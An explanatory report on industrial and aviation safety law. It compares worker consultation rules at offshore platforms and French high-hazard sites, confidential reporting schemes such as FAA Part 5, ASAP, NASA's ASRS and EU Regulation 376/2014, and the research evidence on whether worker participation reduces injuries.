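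Under the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989*, the platform's manager divides the workforce into at least two constituencies of 3 to 40 people, by work area, activity, employer or some other objective criterion. Each constituency can elect one representative. A candidate needs a nominator and a seconder from the same constituency, and if more than one person stands, the manager holds a secret ballot. Elections take place every two years.

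The manager has a lot of control over this process because they both draw the boundaries and run the vote. The rules partly offset this by letting workers object to the proposed boundaries when the manager first sets them. Workers can also complain to the government about an unfair ballot, and the minister can then annul the result and order a new vote.

Once elected, a representative can investigate hazards, accidents and complaints from colleagues. They can inspect any part of the platform after giving written notice, as long as they haven't inspected that part in the previous three months. They can also inspect the scene of a reportable incident once it is safe. If two representatives see an imminent risk of serious injury, they raise it with the manager, who must send a written report to a government inspector. A representative can also contact the inspector directly "by the fastest practicable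 means". But representatives cannot stop the work themselves, so they have less power than the elected representatives the US Chemical Safety Board recommended for Washington State's refineries.

The platform's owner must also set up a safety committee, which meets at least every three months. It consists of the manager, one other person appointed by management, all the representatives and anyone the committee unanimously co-opts. Worker representatives will usually outnumber managers, but the committee can only make recommendations.

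The operator must also consult representatives when it prepares its safety case, a document that sets out the platform's major hazards and how the company controls them. According to the HSE's enforcement guide *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, a 2005 amendment extended this duty to reviews and revisions. Representatives are entitled to a written summary of the case, can read all of it and can have copies of any parts they need for their work. The case must include a summary of how the operator consulted them, which inspectors can check with the representatives, whereas US plants do not have to record their consultations.

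The British rules have not always worked as intended. HSE acknowledges that consultation on changes to safety cases has not always been effective, and that some representatives may not get enough time off for their duties, particularly contractors with nobody to cover for them. *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011), in the trade magazine SHP, reported that 41 HSE inspections of 25 companies found most were complying. Some thirty years after the disaster, industry and union officials told Upstream, an oil industry newspaper, that the system was failing the workers it was meant to protect. Both accounts could be true, because a company can hold every ballot and meeting on time and still ignore what the representatives tell it.

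Unions had wanted to appoint offshore safety representatives themselves, as they could in other British industries under rules dating from 1977. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords that Cullen had accepted that union appointment could be of some benefit, mainly because union backing helps representatives resist pressure. But few offshore employers recognised unions, and Cullen endorsed the elected scheme. That seems reasonable, because a union scheme would have left many platforms without any representatives, though an elected representative may have to face the manager alone.

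In a later speech, reported in The Press and Journal's *Staff 'must be free to speak out on safety'*, Cullen said that workers afraid of recrimination need "real freedom to speak out". *Prevention Policy*, a chapter of the European Union's 2013 directive on offshore oil and gas safety, requires national authorities to accept confidential reports of safety and environmental concerns from anyone, and to investigate them without revealing who made them. Operators must tell their employees and contractors how to use the system. Seveso III, which the EU adopted a year earlier, has no equivalent for a refinery on land. Britain has since left the EU but kept a route for such reports, and HSE's *Confidential Reporting to OMAR* directs safety concerns to HSE and environmental ones to a separate regulator.

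### French safety committees after Toulouse

On September 21, 2001, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a study for the European Commission, reports 31 deaths and nearly 2,500 injuries. Subcontractors did much of the handling in the building that exploded, and the plant's reliance on outside firms became central to the debate that followed.

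France already had workplace health and safety committees (CHSCT), which brought the employer together with staff representatives. A law of July 30, 2003 (Law 2003-699) widened their role at the most hazardous sites, broadly those in Seveso's upper tier. The employer had to consult the committee before outsourcing work that its own staff had been doing, if the work carried particular risks. It also had to consult the committee on a list of posts that mattered for the site's safety, including those that only its own employees could fill. When the operator applied for a permit, the committee could bring in an outside expert on industrial risks. For questions about contractors, the law added representatives of the outside firms and their workers to the committee.

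These powers covered decisions to contract out work, which the US federal rules largely leave out. A refinery in Texas can contract out its maintenance without consulting anyone, unless the decision also changes its equipment or procedures. A French committee could not block such a decision, but it was told in advance and could ask who would do the work.

In 2017 the French government merged these committees with the works councils and staff delegates into a single social and economic committee, and companies had until the start of 2020 to make the change. The special consultation rights at high-hazard sites passed to the new committee. At these sites the committee must include a health and safety commission, however few staff they have, while most other employers need one only if they have at least 300 staff. The commission prepares the committee's work, but only the full committee has the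 formal right to be consulted and to appoint experts.

Workers at a French chemical site therefore lost little on paper. The change may matter more in practice, because the same elected representatives now handle the company's finances, restructuring plans and safety. When a site is cutting jobs, they may struggle to get a safety problem such as a worn valve onto the agenda.

### Comparing the European and American rules

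The table compares the main rules, with the French entry describing the 2003 law as it now operates.

| Rule | Who takes part | On what | If the employer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| US PSM standard | Employees and their representatives | Hazard analyses and the development of the safety programme | OSHA can issue a citation |
| Seveso III | Staff and long-term contractors (upper tier) | Internal emergency plans, plus unspecified involvement in the SMS | National law sets the penalty |
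| Framework Directive | Workers or their representatives | All questions of safety and health at work | Workers can appeal to the national authority |
| UK offshore rules | Representatives elected by the whole workforce | Safety cases, hazards, accidents and complaints | The breach is a criminal offence |
| French rules for high-hazard sites | Staff committee, sometimes with contractors | Risky subcontracting and safety-critical posts, among other things | Obstructing the committee is an offence |

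European law generally does more than the PSM standard to include contractors. The standard's consultation clause does not mention them, whereas Article 12(4) names long-term contractors, and on a British platform they vote alongside everyone else.

American law gives workers a stronger role in the technical work. Seveso III requires operators to identify their hazards systematically but, unlike the PSM standard, does not require an employee on the team that does this or give workers a right to read the analysis. The PSM standard also applies at much smaller quantities. Its threshold for chlorine is about 0.7 tonnes, so it would cover a plant in Ohio with two tonnes. The same plant in Belgium would fall outside Seveso III, and its workers would rely on the general duty to consult.

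The remedies differ too. In American law, protection from retaliation is separate from the PSM standard. The Framework Directive puts consultation, protection from disadvantage and the right of appeal in one article, and the EU added a separate Whistleblower Directive in 2019. A European representative who loses the argument over the refinery alarm can use the right of appeal to ask the authority to decide whether the alarm is good enough, even if the company consulted everyone it should have. An American operator can also complain to OSHA, but would probably have to show that the plant broke a specific requirement, because rejecting a recommendation is not a breach in itself.

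## How does confidential reporting work in aviation?

The chemical rules mostly involve workers at planned moments, such as a hazard analysis or the writing of an emergency plan, while aviation law relies more on reports that employees can submit at any time. Many warning signs in aviation are small errors that only one person knows about. A mechanic who accidentally misses a step may leave no trace, and the aircraft may fly safely for months. If she thinks she could lose her licence by admitting the mistake, she has good reason to keep quiet. Aviation authorities have therefore combined reporting channels with limits on punishment.

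### What employers must provide

In the United States, the employer's duty comes from 14 CFR Part 5, the FAA's rule on safety management systems. Section 5.71(a)(7) (eCFR) requires a confidential system in which employees can report hazards, issues, concerns, occurrences and incidents, and propose solutions and safety improvements, without concern of reprisal. Employees can use it even if nothing has gone wrong, and they don't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. For example, a baggage handler could suggest better lighting on the ramp.

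The confidential reporting requirement is in the part of the rule on safety assurance, so the company must analyse the reports as data. If it finds a hazard that an outside organisation could address, it must also warn that organisation. The FAA gives the example of pilots who notice that landings at one airport have become more difficult. One report might mean little, but several should prompt the airline to assess the problem and notify the airport.

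Part 5 leaves the other details to the employer. It sets no deadline for dealing with a report and does not require a reply to the person who sent it, although companies must explain to their staff in general why they have taken safety actions. It also does not give employees a say in how the system works or require that any of them be among the people who read the reports.

The company's safety policy must also contain a reporting policy, which defines what employees have to report, and a document that defines unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for disciplinary action. The company must communicate the safety policy throughout the organisation.

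The ban on reprisals and the company's discipline policy can conflict when a report reveals the reporter's own misconduct. Several companies told the FAA they feared the ban would stop them from acting on intentional malicious acts. The FAA replied that the ban does not override the discipline policy, and that a company can still punish behaviour such as wilful disregard of its procedures. Part 5 does not define "reprisal", so a nervous pilot would want to read the discipline policy before filing a report. The company has no duty to consult her when it drafts that policy.

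Part 5 also requires a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. The National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, objected that a company's highest priority is to sustain itself by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. The FAA kept the wording but said the wording created no new standard of performance. An employee could quote the code to a manager who overrode her report, but she probably couldn't enforce it.

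### What the 2024 rule changed

The 2015 version of Part 5 already required airlines to run a confidential reporting system. The April 2024 amendment added the words about reprisal, which the FAA said made explicit what it had always intended. The amendment also extended all of Part 5 to more companies.

Airlines had until May 28, 2025 to revise their existing systems. Charter and commuter operators and commercial air tour companies have until May 28, 2027 to set up a system and declare to the FAA that it complies. New applicants for these authorisations need a system from the start. Some manufacturers hold both a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate, which allows them to build it. They had to submit a plan by November 28, 2024 and must have the system running by May 28, 2027. The 2027 deadline also applies to existing manufacturers that build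 under a licensed design, and to those that license their designs to others.

According to the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024), the agency does not have to accept an airline's or charter operator's safety management system before it takes effect, but it can ask for evidence later. This means small companies don't have to wait for approval, but a badly designed reporting channel could run for some time before an inspector looked at it.

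Small companies also worried about confidentiality. In a charter firm with three pilots, everyone will know who complained about the runway lights at a particular airport. The FAA acknowledged the problem but thought that even small organisations could adopt written policies on confidentiality and reprisals. It exempted only operators whose single pilot does every safety-related job alone, because that pilot has no one else to report to.

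Another commenter wanted to let companies choose anonymous reporting, because employees might find it more comfortable. The FAA allows this if the system is properly set up, but does not prefer it, because anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. An employer could offer both confidential and anonymous reporting. An employee who has just seen her supervisor falsify a record might report it anonymously, while one with an idea for a better checklist would have no reason to hide her name.

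### Summaries for the regulator

Manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product must send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months. Congress required this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which it passed after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The summaries let the FAA learn about concerns among factory and design staff without relying on whistleblowers.

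Some commenters expected the duty to discourage employees from raising problems, because employees might think a regulator would scrutinise them personally. The FAA answered that Congress had left it no choice, that the summaries should contain no confidential or proprietary information, and that federal law protects them from public disclosure. It did not extend the duty to airlines because their summaries would not have the same protection.

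A trade association for parts makers also asked what the FAA would do with the summaries, since the law does not require it to act on them. This objection seems stronger than the worry about scrutiny. The company writes the summary and could reduce thirty complaints about rushed inspections to a line about "production scheduling". The FAA can ask for the underlying data, but it would need a reason to ask.

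### The international standard

Part 5 implements Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, writes the annex. It applies to governments, not companies. ICAO adopted the annex's second amendment on June 23, 2025. The resulting third edition applies from November 26, 2026, and replaces the edition that had applied since November 2019.

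ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation for regulators in the Middle East, lists separate chapters on state safety programmes, companies' safety management systems and "safety intelligence". Safety intelligence broadly means what regulators and companies can learn by collecting and analysing safety data, including employee reports.

The 2019 edition already required states to run both mandatory and voluntary reporting systems and to protect people who reported voluntarily. It also required a company's safety policy to include the circumstances in which disciplinary action would not apply, whereas Part 5 requires the policy to define the conditions in which it does. In principle the two rules are equivalent, but a mechanic deciding whether to report would probably find a list of protected cases more reassuring than a list of offences.

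The FAA considers Part 5 consistent with Annex 19 and says a company that complies with one complies with the other. Several industry bodies and a university aviation safety programme pointed to differences between the two, and some warned that firms flying abroad might have to run two systems. Governments can add their own requirements, as the United States did with the code of ethics.

### The Aviation Safety Action Program

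The Part 5 duty protects a reporter from her employer, but not from the FAA, which can suspend a licence or impose a fine. Many US airlines deal with this through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a voluntary agreement between a company, the FAA and usually a union. Each group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics, has a separate arrangement. The FAA issued its first ASAP guidance in January 1997. The current terms are in its *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an advisory circular with a model agreement attached. An ASAP satisfies the Part 5 duty for the employees it covers, and the company must provide another confidential channel for everyone else.

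An event review committee handles the reports. It has one representative from the company, one from the union or employee group, and an FAA inspector. The members decide by consensus whether to accept each report into the programme and what corrective action to recommend. They have consensus when every member can accept a decision, even if some don't think it is the best one. The members' managers should not overrule or pressure them.

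If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the reporter. Neither the FAA nor the company may normally use the report, or what the committee learns from it, to start or support a punishment. Since 2018 federal law has presumed that a report qualifies, so the committee needs a reason to keep one out. The circular provides for excluding reports that involve:

- criminal activity, drugs, alcohol, other substance abuse or intentional falsification, known as the "Big Five";
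- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it;
- an intentional breach of a regulation, except in some in-flight emergencies;
- events outside the reporter's job;
- a repeat of an earlier violation with the same cause, if the committee has already dealt with it once.

The committee has some discretion over repeat violations and late reports. If the members cannot agree on whether to accept a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. The union therefore takes part in the decision but cannot veto it, and the company cannot block a report that the FAA wants to accept.

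If a report is excluded because of the Big Five, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence, pass it to the police and let the company use it for discipline. If it is excluded for another reason, the FAA learns the basic facts, such as the date, the flight and the apparent violation, and can begin its own investigation, but it cannot take further evidence from the report. This is a sensible compromise, although a reporter who misjudges her own conduct will still have alerted the FAA to the apparent violation.

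The FAA does not publish national figures for these programmes and keeps the aggregate data on an internal site. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs ASAPs for charter and business operators, received 760 reports of 432 events between January and June 2026. Of the reports, 703 (more than 92 percent) were "sole-source", meaning that all the available evidence of the event came from the programme, so the authorities would probably not have learned about it otherwise.

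Changes in the number of reports are harder to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports that year, fewer than the year before. The foundation took the fall as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working, but it also planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". During 2025 it had cautioned that participation might have dropped, and AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought this could be the more likely explanation because reports to NASA's separate system had stayed high. An employer can't tell from the count alone whether its staff have fewer problems or have stopped reporting them.

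### A missed step, from report to fix

Suppose a mechanic replaces a hydraulic pump on the night shift. The last step on the work card is a leak check under pressure. Just before she reaches that step, her supervisor calls her to another aircraft. At the end of the shift she signs off the whole card. At home the next morning, she realises she never did the check, and the aircraft has already left.

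She must first phone the airline's maintenance control so that someone can inspect the pump at the next stop. Then she files an ASAP report. The programme's manager logs it and sends it to the committee, either in full or with her name removed. The FAA inspector has to attend the meeting because the report concerns an apparent breach of the regulations.

Her signature is her greatest risk. If she signed knowing that she had not done the check, that would be intentional falsification, and the programme could not protect her. If she believed she had done it, the signature was a mistake, and the circular's definition of falsification excludes mistakes and inadvertent omissions. The committee may interview her and the supervisor to find out which it was. A tired mechanic signing twelve boxes at six in the morning could plausibly make that mistake, but the members would have to judge whether she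 did.

The company may not discipline her based on her ASAP report, but it may act on information it obtains independently, and on a strict reading the phone call could count as such information. The call may also mean that hers is no longer a sole-source report, and the committee could then consider whether she filed it promptly. An airline that punished someone for making that call would soon receive fewer calls, so a sensible manager would not discipline her. The FAA's promise does not depend on the manager's judgment, because it covers any report that the committee accepts and does not later exclude.

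If the committee accepts the report, it can recommend corrective action for the mechanic, such as an hour of training on work cards. This action should not appear in her training record or personnel file. If she refuses, the committee excludes her report and the FAA can open a case. If an inspector also signed the card without checking the pump, the committee can invite him to file his own report. If he declines, the committee refers his part to the FAA, because her report does not protect him.

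The committee can also recommend a change to the system, such as giving the leak check its own card and signature. The company can adopt, modify or reject the idea, but the programme's manager must record the response and the reason for any refusal. The US chemical rule treats a hazard team's recommendations in much the same way. However, the FAA sits on the committee and sees the refusal, whereas OSHA would learn of a chemical plant's refusal only through an inspection or a complaint.

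The airline can use a separate voluntary disclosure programme to report that it flew an aircraft with incomplete maintenance. The FAA can accept the disclosure even though it first heard about the violation from the mechanic. When the committee closes the case, it tells the mechanic how it resolved her report. Once a year, the committee must review its records to check that its fixes have worked and that no later change, such as a new manual, has undone them.

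### NASA's reporting system

The mechanic could also report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is open to anyone, whether or not their employer has ASAP. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

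The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA began operating it on April 15, 1976. An analyst screens each report and can contact the writer with questions. NASA then time-stamps and returns the strip that identifies the writer, keeps no copy, and deletes other details that could identify anyone involved. The report is anonymous from then on. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached reporters' confidentiality.

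The stamped strip is valuable to the reporter. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
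4. The person can prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

A reporter can send as many reports as she likes, but once the FAA has recorded a finding against her, she cannot use the waiver for another violation within five years. The waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, which excludes some that were not deliberate. Shackelford, a US law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals from FAA penalties, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still denied the waiver because it was not inadvertent. A federal appeals court had explained the distinction in 1982, in the case of an airline captain who landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently,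 but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never meant it to fall, because they chose to put it there.

Reports of crimes and accidents lose all protection. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached, and copies the FAA on both. NASA therefore tells people not to send such reports to the system.

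The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months and has collected over 2.3 million. In February 2026, a short month, it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, flight attendants 1,302 and mechanics only 260, or about 3 percent. Mechanics may have fewer events to report, or may be less used to the system. Pilots also have a particular incentive to report, because air traffic control can catch some of their errors on radar, and a stamped strip is useful protection then.

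NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month to organisations that might be able to fix the problems, but it can't order them to act. The mechanic's report might help show that several airlines have trouble with the same pump, but NASA would not ask her employer why its leak check shares a card with eleven other steps. The ASAP committee exists to ask that question, so it makes sense for her to file both reports. Some companies can send NASA copies of the reports they receive internally.

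### Europe's Regulation 376/2014

The European Union covers mandatory and voluntary reporting in a single law, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies directly, unlike a directive such as Seveso III.

In Europe, some people, including pilots in command, air traffic controllers, and staff who design, build or maintain aircraft, must report certain listed occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. The list includes releasing an aircraft from maintenance with a remaining fault that endangers flight safety. The mechanic with the missed leak check would therefore have a legal duty to report in Europe if the omission was serious enough, whereas her ASAP report in the United States is voluntary.

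Each company must run a voluntary reporting system for any other event or hazard an employee thinks relevant. If the company's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, the company must generally send preliminary results to the authority within 30 days of the report and final results within three months. Part 5 has no equivalent deadlines. European companies must regularly tell employees and contractors what action they have taken, a duty similar to the one in Part 5.

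To protect the source, the regulation requires the company to appoint people to handle reports independently. Other staff may see names and personal details only where this is absolutely necessary to investigate the event, and national authorities may not store names in their databases. The employer may not penalise an employee on the basis of a report, and the same protection covers contractors and colleagues whom the report mentions. In the American programme, by contrast, the inspector who signed the mechanic's card must file his own report to be protected.

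Governments must also not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations they learn of only from a report. But this protection is subject to national criminal law, so prosecutors in some countries may still be able to act.

The regulation also defines just culture, under which people should not be punished for acts and decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts should not be tolerated. After consulting staff representatives, each company must adopt internal rules explaining how it applies these principles. A national body can ask to review the rules, and employees can complain to it if the company breaks them.

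This is the closest the main aviation reporting laws come to the consultation duties in the chemical rules. In practice, the representatives and the company would have to discuss who decides whether an error was gross negligence, whether that person is also the employee's line manager, and what happens until the decision is made. The employer can still adopt rules the representatives dislike, but the representatives will have seen the draft and can tell their colleagues whether to trust it.

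The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Protection for the reporter | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's system under Part 5 | The company | No reprisal for reporting | Conduct that the company's discipline policy forbids |
| ASAP | Company, employee and FAA representatives | No FAA action, and no discipline based on the report | The Big Five, reckless or intentional breaches, some repeat violations |
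| ASRS | NASA | No fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record a violation | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, late reports, a violation in the past five years |
| Regulation 376/2014 | The company or the national authority | No penalty from the employer, and limits on state proceedings | Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk |

### Where the protection ends

None of the four arrangements protects deliberate wrongdoing. This is easy to defend when a pilot flew drunk, but harder when someone breaks a rule on purpose for ordinary reasons. Suppose the mechanic knowingly skipped the leak check because the shift was short of staff and everyone on it did the same. An ASAP committee would have to exclude her report because her conduct was intentional, although the supervisor who arranged the shift may deserve more of the blame. European law might protect her, depending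 on whether the authorities regarded a routine shortcut as wilful misconduct.

Safety managers need to hear about this kind of habit because it means a safeguard on paper no longer exists in practice. The American rules make admitting it risky for the people involved. A mechanic could still report the short staffing as a hazard without describing her own actions, and a careful union representative would probably advise her to do that, but the company would learn less.

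Federal law stops the FAA from releasing ASAP reports to the public, but it also does not clearly stop a judge from ordering an airline to hand them over in a lawsuit. American judges have disagreed about this. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for ASAP material in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to do so in litigation over a crash at Lexington by Comair, a regional airline. A reporter can't know in advance whether a court will protect a report. The risk falls more on the airline, which might pay damages, than on the employee, but it could make the airline's lawyers wary of a programme that produces so much candid evidence.

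European law also leaves room for courts. Aviation and judicial authorities are expected to agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information. The strength of the protection will therefore differ from country to country.

The American programme also depends on its members' goodwill, because the model agreement lets any party withdraw at any time and for any reason. In 2008 the pilots' programmes at several US airlines, including American Airlines and Comair, lapsed when unions and managers disagreed over discipline. Broadly, the unions wanted firmer guarantees that managers would not punish pilots for what they reported, while managers wanted to keep their power to act on information from other sources. The same clause about independent information would leave the mechanic unsure about her phone call.

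A lapse today would do less damage than in 2008. The model agreement continues to protect reports already in progress. Part 5, which did not exist in 2008, would require the airline to keep some confidential channel for its staff, and NASA's system would continue to operate. But the FAA's promise to take no action would not cover new reports, and the union would lose its seat on the committee, leaving the company to read the reports alone.

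## Do worker participation and confidential reporting make work safer?

The chemical and aviation rules assume that companies prevent more accidents when workers can tell them what is going wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting injuries, since major accidents are too rare to compare. Studies of participation have had mixed results, though some that count only serious injuries find fewer where workers have a union. The best evidence on confidential reporting comes from railroads, where derailments fell at some of the sites that tried it.

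### What researchers can count

A factory with 500 workers might have two or three serious injuries a year, so a survey of several hundred factories gives researchers enough cases to compare. Major accidents are far rarer. EPA counted 81 reportable accidents in 2023 among the more than 10,000 facilities in its Risk Management Program, or less than one for every hundred facilities. If better consultation cut that rate by a fifth, a study would need about 350 accidents among plants without it and 280 among plants with it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the 2023 rate, the study would have to follow about 4,300 plants in each group for ten years, which would include most of the facilities in the programme. Even if EPA's 2024 participation duties worked quite well, a trial at a few hundred plants would probably not produce the accident data the agency wants.

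Researchers therefore use injuries as a substitute, but they can count only the injuries that someone records. A worker who trusts her manager, or who has a union to defend her, is more likely to report a sprained wrist. Participation can therefore raise the recorded injury rate while the real rate falls. Deaths and severe injuries are harder to hide, so they make a better measure, though they are rarer.

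Counts of hazard reports are even harder to interpret, because a rise can mean that a workplace has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to speak. In rail yards, a train sometimes runs through a switch that is set against it and damages the switch. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes a site where the railroad recorded an average of 0.3 incidents a month in the category that mainly covers these events, from three years before the reporting programme began until nearly three years after. Over the remaining two years or so, the average was 2.8. People at the site said that the programme had helped the railroad to keep better track of damaged switches. Although the count rose, the yard's rate of derailments caused by human error fell by 41 percent under the programme. At another site,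 people had to explain to sceptical colleagues that damaged switches had not become more common and that the railroad was now hearing about them.

### Safety committees in British factories

A 1990 national survey of British workplaces was apparently the first in any country to ask about both injuries and safety arrangements. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995) used it to compare 432 private manufacturing plants, grouped by eight types of safety arrangement. These ranged from joint safety committees where unions chose all the employee members to management acting alone.

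Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to repeat the analysis in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* and reported its original results. The estimated rate was 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers dealt with safety alone. It was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee, and 4.9 lower where there was a committee but unions chose none of its employee members.

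British regulators cited the 1995 study as showing that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50 percent fewer injuries. *The Union Effect*, a pamphlet from the TUC, Britain's union federation, cites it too. The government also relied on the study when it drafted rules to let employers consult workers individually, without a representative. The government's cost-benefit analysis used the study's estimate that having a representative but no committee reduced injuries by 33 percent, and assumed that individual consultation would do about as well. That estimate was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it, and the study had not looked at individual consultation.

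Nichols and colleagues could not reproduce the original study's main results. They built a very similar sample of 436 plants from the same survey and estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers acted alone, against 4.1 to 4.8 for nearly all the other arrangements. The only arrangement with a significant effect covered 12 plants. The original model had 42 variables for 432 plants, so some categories had very few cases, and small differences in how the two teams sorted the plants changed the results. The average observed rate in manufacturing was 5.3, which makes the original baseline of 10.6 look high.

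When all forms of joint arrangement were grouped together, the injury rate was 2.9 per 1,000, against 3.4 for management alone. A reduction of about 15 percent would be worth having, but the difference just missed statistical significance. In the 1998 survey, which used a broader definition of injury and had 288 usable plants, the difference was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3.

Other analyses of the 1998 survey had mixed results. Nichols and colleagues describe one, by Hillage and colleagues, that found fewer injuries where unions chose all the members of a general committee, but more where a dedicated safety committee had no members chosen by a union. Fenn and Ashby found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had unions and joint arrangements. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) acknowledged in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* that most studies using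 the British surveys had failed to link unions with lower injury rates.

Dangerous workplaces give workers a reason to organise. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions tend to organise accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. If so, simply comparing injury rates in union and non-union workplaces could make unions that reduce injuries look ineffective or even harmful. Nichols and colleagues doubted Litwin's statistics, which used only a fraction of the available cases, but took the underlying problem seriously. At the time of the 1990 survey, only workplaces with a union had the right to call for a safety committee, so it was hard to separate the effects of unions from those of committees.

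Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this in the 1998 data by using average pay to help predict which plants would have joint arrangements. After the correction, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without, a large and significant difference. But the correction works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, and dangerous jobs may well pay more. The estimated effect ranges from 4 to 28 percent depending on the method, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. The researchers concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and thought the surveys could not show which arrangement works best.

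### Unions in coal mines and on building sites

Deaths in American coal mines are a more reliable measure, because a mine cannot easily hide them. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths, and the differences were greatest in larger mines. But they also had more non-traumatic injuries and more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this is because non-union mines probably leave many less severe injuries out of their records.

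In *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* (2021), the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, describes its study of compensation claims from industrial, commercial and institutional construction firms in Ontario between 2012 and 2018. Union firms had lower rates of claims for injuries that kept someone off work, and the gap ranged from 25 percent in electrical work to 72 percent in industrial maintenance and repair. An earlier study by the institute found that union firms were also more likely to report injuries that did not keep anyone off work. Two industries in two countries therefore show the same pattern of fewer serious injuries and more minor ones on record, as one would expect if unions both prevent harm and make people more willing to report it.

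These studies do not isolate the effect of participation, because a union can also negotiate for better equipment or back a miner who refuses a dangerous task. Well-run companies might also be more willing to accept a union, a selection effect opposite to the one in the British factories. According to Stanford Law School, Morantz controlled for the mine's size, state, productivity and extraction method, among other factors, but such controls cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as how careful the owner was. Earlier studies found no relationship between unions and mine safety in previous decades, so the effect may also be limited to the period studied.

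### A Finnish law on worker voice

Studying a law that requires some firms to listen to their workers avoids much of the selection problem, because those firms did not choose to take part. In 1991 Finland gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in outcomes at covered firms with changes at firms the law did not cover. If outcomes in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change at the covered firms is the effect of the law.

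Labour productivity rose at the covered firms, which fits the idea that managers learn useful things from their staff. The firms also dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed. The law did not affect how often workers quit, and its effects on job quality were small at most. In an earlier version of the paper, Harju and colleagues included health in their measures of job quality, along with job security, wages and workers' own assessments. They also found similarly limited effects there from a 2008 law on shop-floor representation.

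The study has the strongest design of those on participation, and it found the least benefit to workers' health. But it did not examine safety committees, and serving on an advisory council is very different from serving on a hazard analysis team. A board member may learn that the firm plans to close a warehouse but never hear about a leaking valve. The results are a good reason to doubt that general rights to representation will do much for safety by themselves, but they are weaker evidence about rules such as the PSM standard, which involve workers in specific technical decisions.

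### What airline reports reveal

Confidential reporting can inform a company even when nobody can measure its effect on accidents. More than 92 percent of reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) were sole-source, meaning that the company would not otherwise have known about the event. This high share doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problems reported. It also depends on how closely a company watches its flights by other means, so it would fall if an operator installed better flight monitoring, even if its reporting programme was as good as before.

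The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2009) examined ASAP and reported that an FAA inspector had complained about the programme's acceptance of a fatal accident. On January 16, 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for the source of an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked the airline's ASAP to accept the event.

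The auditors thought ASAP was potentially valuable but called it "a missed opportunity". They said poor implementation and guidance by the FAA had led to inconsistent use and potential abuse. AIN (2009) reported that they wanted the agency to stress that the programme is not an amnesty, require inspectors to look into repeated reports of the same concern, and build a central database to spot trends. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* adds that they asked for clearer rules on which events to exclude.

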